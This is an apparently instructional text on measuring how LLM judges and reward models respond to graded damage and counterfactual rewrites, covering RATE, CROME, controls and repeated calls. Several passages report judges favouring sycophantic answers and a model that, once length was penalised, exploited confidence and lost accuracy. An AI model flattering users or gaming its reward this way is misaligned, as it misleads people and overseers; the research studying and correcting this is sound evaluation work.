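Raising the severity setting sometimes doesn't increase the damage. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers in five ways at severities of 0.3 and 0.6, and asked a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between the original and the damaged version. For truncation, the severity (s) is the share of sentences cut from the end. Padding repeats sentences at the end of the answer, and the paper gives the number repeated as ⌈s × (0.5 + s)⌉. Before rounding, this is 0.24 at the lower severity and 0.66 at the higher one, so both repeat one sentence. Similarly, a rule that alters numbers leaves an answer without numbers unchanged, and the tester has to discard the pair because neither version is better.

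Padding is a useful kind of damage because it makes an answer both longer and worse. A judge that prefers long answers will pass a truncation test but fail a padding test. KC's judge chose the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each language had ten original answers and forty verdicts, so the English and Hindi rates represent three and ten verdicts. Across all five kinds of damage, excluding ties, the judge preferred the original in 81.5% of comparisons in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. KC pooled the two severities, so the results don't include a response curve. Walsh and Ivan tried a much larger dose of padding, repeating each answer in full, and their system's average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82.

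The same number of edits is a larger dose in a short text than in a long one. In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) damaged texts at the level of characters, words and sentences, usually in a minor and a major degree. At the character level, they deleted characters or added typing errors. At the word level, a model introduced grammatical errors or replaced names and figures with invented ones. Sentence-level damage included shuffled sentences and wrong story endings. In news summaries averaging 340 characters, the minor dose was 10 characters (3%) and the major dose was 50 (15%). Story endings averaged 39 characters and had a single dose of 5 characters (13%), close to the major dose for summaries. The judges did best on the story endings, perhaps partly because this dose was large relative to the text.

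Wang and colleagues had each model score 100 texts per dataset before and after damage. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score changes by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises. It gives a p-value, the probability of drops at least this consistent if the damage made no difference. They then combined the p-values for the different criteria and converted the result into a "discernment score":

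D = log₀.₀₅(p)

A p-value of 0.05 gives D = 1 and a p-value of 0.0025 gives D = 2. Most of the models averaged above 1. Summaries of biomedical articles were the hardest, where every model except GPT-4 Turbo scored below 1 on at least one kind of damage. The later version of *DHP Benchmark* extends the comparison to 19 models from eight families. A high D means that the score almost certainly dropped, but it doesn't measure how far. With 1,000 texts instead of 100, the same small drop would produce a much higher D.

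Different kinds of noise can also produce very different amounts of change at the same setting. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a setting of 0.3 altered from 16% to 47% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). The tester should therefore measure the change in every altered text and plot that measurement, rather than the setting, on the horizontal axis.

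### How judges responded to deleted steps and false details

Kanda and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original workflow, a variant and a rubric with scores from 0 to 5, which they rescaled to 0–1. They compared this judge with several formulas, including Graph F1, which matches steps by meaning and measures how much of their structure two workflows share.

| Change and measure | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
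| Steps deleted, judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Steps deleted, Graph F1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Steps merged, judge | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Steps merged, Graph F1 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Steps reworded, judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Steps reworded, Graph F1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The judge did better than the formula on reworded steps, which should not affect the score. But it hardly distinguished a workflow missing a third of its steps from one missing half. The rubric may explain this, because it assigns a 2 to a workflow that omits several key steps, which fits both two and three missing steps out of six. Before concluding that the model can't detect the difference, a tester should try a rubric that scores the two cases differently.

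The scale also has no unaltered workflows. The judge gave reworded workflows almost full marks, so it would probably have scored the originals near 1 too. If so, removing one step lowered the score by about a third of the scoring range, more than removing any further step did, and the largest drop in the curve comes before the first measured dose.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) built a scale of factual errors in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"). They started with correct answers to 100 questions and had a model paraphrase each one to make the zero level, A0. A program picked out the factual details in each answer and dropped any that shared words with the question. A model ranked the remaining details by importance, and the pipeline spread important and unimportant ones over four groups. At each level from A1 to A4, a model falsified one more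 group, keeping the earlier errors.

They then measured how closely the scores followed the levels. A Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell in a straight line as the level rose, and a Kendall correlation of −1 would mean that it fell with every increase in level, by any amount.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six model judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS factual correctness, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
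| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splitting claims, second model comparing them | −0.83 | −0.94 |

The factual-correctness metric in the RAGAS software package uses a model to break both the answer and the reference into single claims and compare them. It tracked the damage better than any of the judges. The two Llama rows suggest that the claim-by-claim method accounts for much of the advantage, since the same model did worse when it just gave a score.

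However, the scale favours RAGAS, because the scale counts falsified details and RAGAS counts claims that don't match, which are nearly the same unit. One question is from whom the United States won its independence. Level A1 moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August, and A2 changes the year, but Britain becomes Spain only at A4. A judge that kept its score high until A4 would correlate poorly with the scale, even though it would be right about whether the answer names the correct country. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some edits leave the core fact unchanged and that the steps vary from one text to another.

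Two evaluators also compared the pipeline's answers with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In 82.5% of 80 comparisons, there was no clear preference. This is decent evidence that the edits fit their intended levels, but the evaluators didn't rate whether the step from A1 to A2 is as large as the step from A3 to A4. Pearson's correlation treats the steps as equal, so Kendall's is the safer figure here.

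### One wrong number in a mathematical solution

A program that follows fixed rules can make more precise edits than a model can. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used such rules to test judges that decide whether the reasoning in a mathematical solution is sound. They took 720 solutions with correct answers to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four damaged copies of each.

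For the first copy, the program chose one number between 40% and 70% of the way through the solution, excluding any that appeared in the question or the answer. It altered the number by adding or subtracting one or two, swapping two digits, or changing a single digit. For the second copy, it removed the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the final answer. For the third, it changed only the final answer, replacing it with a wrong number. For the fourth, it put that same wrong number everywhere the correct answer occurred. Each judge gave three verdicts per copy, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the percentage of solutions accepted.

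| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of reasoning removed | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Final answer wrong | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

None of the judges reacted to the wrong number in the middle of the solution. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but accepted more of them when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. If the dose were the number of altered figures, these two judges would be accepting more solutions at the higher dose here.

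Taşaltı and colleagues also sorted the edits by relative size, |new − old| / |old|. When the wrong answer appeared throughout the solution, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of solutions if the answer was within 1% of the correct one and 26% if it was more than double the correct value. When the edit changed a number in the middle of the solution, size made no such difference, and every judge accepted at least 86% of solutions in every size group. Relative size therefore gives a steep acceptance curve for the first kind of error but a flat one for the second.

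The curve may be flat because some of the edits changed side calculations that had no bearing on the result. Most of these solutions are very long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, and nobody checked by hand whether later steps used the altered number. This explanation doesn't apply to the wrong final answers, which the judges should have rejected every time.

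In Ghafouri's clinical transcripts, each with exactly one error, judges also detected some types of error better than others. The detection score is the share of faulty transcripts a judge flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts it flagged. Given the full transcript, the judges averaged between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 for misreported clinical values. In nine of 40 sampled verdicts that wrongly passed a transcript, the explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record, so the judge had noticed the error but not counted it.

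A test with several kinds of damage should have a separate curve for each. Counting a wrong dose and a misreported value together as "two errors" would hide that the judge nearly always catches the first and often misses the second.

### A worked scale for a 200-word answer

Suppose the accurate summary of the bridge article is 200 words long and makes 20 checkable claims. The tester writes eight false claims, each replacing an accurate one to keep the length constant, and applies them in doses of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with each larger dose including all the errors from the smaller ones.

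| False claims | Edits added at this dose | Words changed in total | Accuracy label | Fluency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | Accurate | Fluent |
| 1 (5%) | Cost: £4 million → £6 million | 1 (0.5%) | Inaccurate | Fluent |
| 2 (10%) | Start of work: March → June | 2 (1%) | Inaccurate | Fluent |
| 4 (20%) | Rust in the eastern → western supports; footpath stays open → closed | 4 (2%) | Inaccurate | Fluent |
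| 8 (40%) | Vote: seven to two → eight to one; duration: nine → five months; paid for by a state grant → local tax; weight limit: ten-tonne → twelve-tonne | 10 (5%) | Inaccurate | Fluent |

The labels are the correct verdicts, which the tester sets before running the judge. If the accuracy criterion allows no false claims, the accuracy label should change at the first error and stay changed. If the criterion allows one minor error, the tester has to decide in advance at which dose the label changes. The fluency label should stay the same at every dose, because the edits leave the grammar intact.

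Someone then has to check every edit against the article. For example, the article might give £4 million for the steelwork and £6 million for the whole project, and the summary might not make clear which it means. The first edit might then be true, and the realised dose would be zero. Or the summary might say elsewhere that work will begin before the spring floods. A June start would contradict that, so a judge could catch the error without consulting the article. February would be a better replacement if it fits the rest of the summary.

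If the wrong cost is always the first edit, the threshold will depend heavily on how noticeable that error is. With many summaries, the tester can vary which kind of detail is changed first, so that errors in costs, dates and votes each appear at every dose.

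## Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

A program can replace one number in the bridge summary without changing any other word, but it can't make the summary friendlier, vaguer or more flattering this way, because those features run through the whole text. To find out how a judge responds to such a feature, a tester can compare existing texts that differ in it or have a language model rewrite texts to change it, but with either method the texts tend to differ in other features too.

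### Comparing texts that already exist

Suppose a reward model has scored a large collection of film reviews, and the tester wants to know whether it favours positive ones. The simplest estimate subtracts one average from another:

naive effect = average score of positive reviews − average score of negative reviews

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains that this difference also includes the effect of anything that accompanies the feature. If the negative reviews contain more typos and sloppier formatting, the estimate can be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment. Collecting more reviews from the same source makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias, because the negative reviews will still contain more typos. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) found a significant bias of this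 kind in estimates of how text affects outcomes in general.

Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) considers a panel of judges whose scores depend on a text's quality and on one nuisance feature, such as length. Quality moves the scores in one pattern (perhaps a lot for the first judge and a little for the second), and length moves them in another. Shin and Sala prove that if quality and length follow independent bell curves of the same width, you can't tell from the scores alone which pattern comes from quality, however many texts the panel scores.

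If we deliberately change a response's length without changing its quality, any pattern in the resulting score changes must come from length. Shin and Sala used this approach to combine the verdicts of a panel of judges. They altered features such as formatting and verbosity, had the same judges score both versions, and gave less weight to the scoring patterns that responded to the edits. Compared with the best existing method on each of 12 datasets, this cut the average error of numerical scores by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy on other verdicts by up to 5.3 percentage points. An older method did slightly better on one dataset of online comments.

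### The average treatment effect

The average treatment effect is the average change in score when texts gain the feature and nothing else changes:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

X is the prompt, R is the judge's score, Y(1) is a reply with the feature and Y(0) is the same reply without it. E is the average over all prompts and replies. Y(1) and Y(0) are a perfect counterfactual pair, with the same topic, length, grammar and style.

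A dataset normally contains only one reply of each pair, and the average effect of the feature may depend on whether that reply has it. Reber and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect among texts that have the feature (the effect on the treated) from the effect among texts that lack it (the effect on the untreated). For example, adding a polite opening to a curt reply might raise its score a lot, while deleting one from a reply full of polite phrases might hardly change the score. In their tests, the two effects sometimes differed substantially. The effect on the untreated is the relevant one for a developer who worries that training will add a feature to answers that lack it.

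The tester also needs to define the feature. The instructions "make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" produce different texts, so the choice of instruction determines which effect the test measures.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) because language models make imperfect counterfactual pairs. When told to change only a review's sentiment, GPT-4o usually corrected the typos as well. The difference in score between the original and the rewrite therefore includes the effect of those corrections.

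Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time:

1. Take an original text and have a model reverse the feature, for instance from negative to positive.
2. Have the model rewrite that result to reverse the feature again, from positive back to negative.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
4. Repeat this for many texts and average the differences.

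Both texts in the comparison have passed through the rewriting model, so both should have clean spelling. The calculation does not use the original's score.

Suppose the original lacks the feature and contains typos. Suppose also that adding the feature raises a reward model's score by 1.0 and correcting the typos raises it by 0.5.

| Text | Feature | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Absent | Present | 2.0 |
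| Rewrite | Present | Corrected | 3.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Absent | Corrected | 2.5 |

The correct effect is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0, the difference between the two rewrites' scores. Subtracting the original's score instead gives 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5, which is 0.5 too high because it includes the effect of the corrections.

If the original has both the feature and the typos, the single-rewrite error has the opposite sign. Suppose the original scores 3.0, its rewrite without the feature scores 2.5, and a second rewrite that restores the feature scores 3.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, while comparing the two rewrites again gives 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0. If a dataset had equally many texts with typos in the group with the feature and the group without it, the single-rewrite errors of +0.5 and −0.5 would cancel. They don't cancel when typos are more common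 in one group, and that same correlation biases the naive comparison.

One of the paper's samples shows a larger unintended change. The original reply asked the user to explain what a "task rabbit" was. When told to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite made the tone less positive but kept the explanation, and it scored 0.094. If we compared only the original and the first rewrite, we would attribute the gain of 0.031 to positive sentiment, although much of it probably came from answering the question. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated sentiment effect of 0.014.

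### Two assumptions and how they fail

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average, and that its random error shrinks as the number of texts grows, if two assumptions hold. One is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The model may correct typos, add headings or shorten sentences, but it must do so equally often when adding the feature and when removing it. The other is that the effect of these changes adds to the rest of the score:

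R = (part that depends on the feature and on what rewriting never changes) + (part that depends on the unintended changes)

Given both assumptions, subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's gives the effect of the feature plus the difference between the effects of the two rewrites' unintended changes. That difference averages zero because both sets of changes come from the same distribution.

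The first assumption fails if the unwanted change appears and disappears with the feature. Another sample from the paper originally lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" provide. The negative rewrite lists what it is "unable to" provide, and the second rewrite restores the positive claim. The scores are 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109. The difference between the two rewrites gives a sentiment effect of 0.070, but the negative version also reverses the content, so an accurate judge that ignores sentiment could produce the same drop. A third rewrite would not help, because the claim changes whenever the sentiment does.

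The assumption can also fail because a second rewrite changes more than the first did. If each pass makes the text a little more polished, text rewritten twice has an advantage over text rewritten once.

The second assumption fails if the unintended changes affect how much the judge rewards the feature. Suppose a judge gives 1.0 for friendliness in clean text but 0.4 in text full of typos. RATE compares two clean texts and reports 1.0, but the relevant figure is 0.4 if the judge's job is to grade hurried messages from customers.

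Some texts have no sensible opposite. One sample reply was a question about whether the user wanted clothes to come out the same size or perfectly square, which is neither positive nor negative. The second rewrite changed the question to whether they were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples and used only datasets where the feature was consistently well defined. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a more systematic procedure, in which a model checks whether the feature applies to the reply and finds the passage that carries it before editing that passage.

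Reading samples is necessary but not very reliable. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers checked 282 claims that models had rewritten after being told to preserve the meaning. They judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the original, but they often disagreed about which ones had changed the meaning. Their agreement was only 0.25 on a kappa statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

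Rewriting twice also helps only with averages of score differences, where increases and decreases can cancel. It doesn't help with a count of changed verdicts, because every change adds to the count. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%, so the first figure is no evidence that it is particularly sensitive to gender. They recommend comparing the targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% level. The same comparison did find a gender bias in guesses of people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect real effects.

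### How well RATE worked

Reber and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the true effect. In one experiment, the feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and varied how many. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with one rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0 points for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

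A second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of length, which should also be about zero. The researchers selected sets of roughly 9,000 reviews, ranging from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly across these sets. Both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The second rewrite made much less difference than in the typo experiment, presumably because correcting typos matters less to a sentiment classifier.

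In a third experiment, the researchers estimated how a reward model responds to helpfulness, selecting examples so that helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. The true effect was unknown, but it should not depend on which examples they selected. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant.

On leading reward models of the time, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One model they tested had been trained to correct several biases of another, including length bias, and RATE showed less improvement than the naive method did. These results depend on GPT-4o's rewrites satisfying the two assumptions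 for length. That is harder to believe than for an opening vowel, because a longer answer usually contains more information, which a judge may be right to value. Rewriting each of 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

### Comparing the judge's preference with people's

A treatment effect shows that a judge responds to a feature, but not whether it should, which isn't obvious for a feature such as a bulleted layout. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) answered this question by asking people to choose between the same pairs of texts.

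They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, using 100 queries for each feature. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion the model could agree with, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o answered every query, rewrote the answer to increase the feature, then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. As in RATE, the two rewrites formed the final pair. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority vote was used.

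Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the judge and the human majority disagree. Ideally, the judge's skew matches the human skew rather than 50%, since people may have good reason to like a feature.

We need the second measure because a judge and the human majority can have equal skews and still disagree. If each prefers the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs, they may have done so in the same 50 pairs or in a different 50. Unequal skews guarantee some disagreement. The four reward models in the study preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, and people preferred it in 33.7%, so the models and people must have disagreed on at least 26.4% of pairs on average.

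Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of cases, but people also preferred it very often, so miscalibration was only about 13% for this feature, compared with above 50% for vagueness. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as pairwise judges, and they preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models didn't favor sycophantic answers more than people did, so a developer can't assume that the two kinds of judge share a bias. Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that strong judges of that generation remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it covers.

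The human votes are a weak standard for some features. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The rate for sycophancy was 74.1%, so among pairs with a clear majority, the voters were unanimous on only about 22% for sycophancy, and on about 16% for length. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time, although the real voters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. If people have no stable preference on a pair, even an excellent judge will often disagree with the majority of three. The difference in skew between 50% and 75 to 85% is therefore better evidence of a sycophancy problem than the miscalibration figure.

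The vagueness result has a different weakness. In the paper's example, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of short points under headings such as "Data Utilization". Asking for broad coverage apparently produced a list, and asking for depth removed it. This breaks RATE's first assumption. The reward models score structured answers higher, so the headings may explain some of their apparent bias toward vagueness.

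### Training on counterfactual pairs

Once a test has found an unwanted preference, a developer can use similar rewrites to train it away, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the worse answer and labelled the better answer as preferred. Then they trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

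On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The average conceals large differences between the features (changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
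| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The intervals for both changes include zero, so these increases may be due to chance. The decrease for length may also be due to chance, and miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon.

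Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The reward models already favoured structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, and the training lowered both preferences further. The design of the examples makes this likely, because the answer with the feature always loses, so the model learns to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. The two answers also differ in quality, so they are not a counterfactual pair, even though one came from a counterfactual rewrite.

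*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a method that trains for both sensitivity and indifference. For sensitivity, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then makes a good answer worse in one of these qualities or a poor answer better. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

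For indifference, CROME takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the correct verdict is a tie, whatever their length or formatting. Nobody has to list the nuisance features in advance or rewrite anything, which avoids rewriting errors in this step. With Δ as the difference between the two scores and σ as the function that turns it into a probability of preference, the penalty for a tied pair is

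−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest when the scores are equal (Δ = 0), where it is about 0.69. It rises to about 1.13 when the scores differ by 2 in either direction.

Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data. These are RewardBench accuracies for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, in per cent:

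| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| CROME | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

Most of CROME's gain is in safety, and RRM does better on both kinds of chat. In versions that compare two answers directly, RRM averaged 82.5% and CROME 87.8%. This version of CROME also beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations in a reconstruction of reWordBench, a set of altered pairs for testing reward models, although it had not trained on those transformations.

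In another test, each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, and GPT-4 compared the choices. It preferred CROME's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 may share some of the biases that CROME is supposed to remove, so the benchmark results are stronger evidence. Training with the quality pairs alone did worse than every version that included tied pairs, which suggests that the tied pairs provide a separate benefit.

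*DynaCF* (2026) also avoids free rewriting, by using fixed rules to change surface features of the training answers. It discards any result that differs too much from the original. In mathematics and code, the numbers and other key elements must stay the same.

A reward model that does well on pairs like these may still be unsafe to train with. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that penalised length. Its answers shortened as intended, from an average of 204 tokens to 170, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The researchers call this bias substitution, because the model learned to exploit another feature once length was penalised. They reviewed 30 published works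 on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to rule it out. A developer who has removed a preference for length should therefore run the test again for confidence, sycophancy and other features, using answers from the newly trained model.

### From two versions to several levels

RATE treats a feature as present or absent, so it gives one difference rather than a response curve. To get a curve for a feature like flattery, a tester needs versions of the same text at several levels of flattery.

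Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, made seven levels of sycophancy for a different purpose: to find the internal features of a model associated with it. They started from a neutral answer and asked a model to make it more sycophantic three times, each time starting from its previous version. They also took three steps in the opposite direction. A judge scored the answers from −10 to +10 for sycophancy and rated several related attributes from 0 to 4. They averaged the scores over 25 prompts.

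| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | −9.2 | −8.5 | −5.8 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Overt flattery | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with the user's beliefs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Politeness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Length in tokens | 351 | 396 | 412 | 454 | 431 | 394 | 370 |

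The score follows the levels closely overall, with a rank correlation of 0.887, but the series has serious problems as a scale of doses. More than half of the total rise happens between −1 and 0, and the score is almost at its maximum by +1. The "neutral" answers are already fairly sycophantic. The upper levels also change more than one feature, since agreement and politeness fall while flattery stays at the top of its scale. By +3 the model was addressing users as supreme beings. If a second judge marked these answers down, the tester could not tell whether flattery, rudeness or absurdity had caused the lower marks.

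*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used five levels instead, and four models' sycophancy ratings rose with each level. This confirms the order of the levels, but we also need to know what else changed between them.

A graded version of RATE could avoid the chain. The tester has a model rewrite the original once, to produce an intermediate text Y*. From Y*, the model then writes each level separately, including level 0. Every text that the judge scores has now passed through exactly two rewrites. The effect of level k is

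τ(k) = E[R(X, Re(Y*, k)) − R(X, Re(Y*, 0))]

where Re(Y*, k) is the intermediate text rewritten to level k. Plotting τ(k) against k gives the response curve.

Each level needs a concrete definition that a person can check by counting, such as zero, one, two or four flattering sentences. Labels like "slightly flattering" and "very flattering" leave the size of the gap between levels up to the rewriting model. At the lower levels, adding neutral sentences of similar length can keep the total length about the same.

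The theorem of Reber and colleagues covers only switching a feature on and off, so it does not apply to this procedure. The same cancellation would work if the unintended changes had the same distribution at every level and their effect on the score were additive. That is a stronger requirement, since a model will probably change the rest of the answer more when it adds four compliments than when it adds one. Suppose a judge gives no credit for flattery but adds 0.1 for every ten extra words, and each level makes the answer ten words longer. The curve will rise by 0.1 per level, just as it could if the judge rewarded flattery.

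The tester can check whether other features changed too by measuring length, exclamation marks, hedging and the number of factual claims at each dose. If one of them rises with the dose, the tester can run a second series that changes only that feature to see how much of the curve it could explain.

When the levels are written separately, the versions are no longer nested, so a higher level may not be more flattering. For flattery, the tester can avoid this by having a model write four compliments once, having a person check them, and using a program to insert one, two or all four into the same answer. The rest of the text then stays identical, and no second rewrite is needed. Tone and vagueness don't come in separate sentences, so for those the tester has to rely on rewriting and on checking the results.

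## Setting up controls, items and repetitions

Suppose a judge gives the clean bridge summary a 9 and the version with one false statement an 8. The false statement may have lowered the score, but the judge might also give the clean summary an 8 on the next run. In a pairwise comparison, it might pick the clean summary only because that text came first. A control is a run where the tester knows what the result should be, so any other result measures one of these other influences. A basic set has four controls: two identical texts, a repeated call, the two texts in swapped positions, and a text with a flaw so clear that every competent judge should catch it.

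### Identical texts

The simplest control for a pairwise judge is the dose-zero pair, which consists of two identical texts. The judge should call it a tie if the prompt allows one. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical texts "dark current", after the small current that flows in a light sensor in the dark.

Their main study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public collection of questions with better and worse answers. Two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, compared the better answer to each question with an exact copy of itself. Each judge used a neutral prompt, which asked for a tie if the answers were about equally good, and a strict prompt, which allowed a preference only for a material advantage. Neither judge expressed a preference in any of the 102 comparisons under either prompt.

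The result can depend on what the copies contain. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 calls with ordinary text, but picked a winner in all 40 with empty text and all 40 with only spaces. Pooling the calls gives a false preference rate of 67%, even though the judge never made this mistake on ordinary text. If the software rejects empty answers before judging, the blank pairs don't matter.

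Exact copies are also an easy test. A harder one uses two texts that differ in wording but deserve the same verdict, and someone must verify that they do. Usami and colleagues had 51 such pairs of ordinary answers but left them out of their main results because nobody had checked them. For computer code, they could prove equality by building 96 small programming tasks, each with two correct solutions written differently, and running both solutions on every permitted input. Three newer judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs, in both orders and under both prompts.

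### Repeated calls

For a judge that scores one text at a time, the equivalent control is to send the same call again. Results can differ between runs even with a fixed model version and the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, set to 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each under these conditions. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10%. The likely causes are rounding differences and the way cloud servers batch requests, but Ayyagari did not test them. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

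A tester who repeats a call must keep everything about it fixed, including the order of the answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. But Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so position bias may account for some of that 13.6%. It may also have affected the paper's estimate that a majority vote needs 11 calls to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time.

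Each repeated call must also make the judge generate a new reply. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, repeated calls through a commercial gateway, 99.8% of the repeats returned exact copies of a stored reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed this from the identifiers attached to the replies, so testers should record them.

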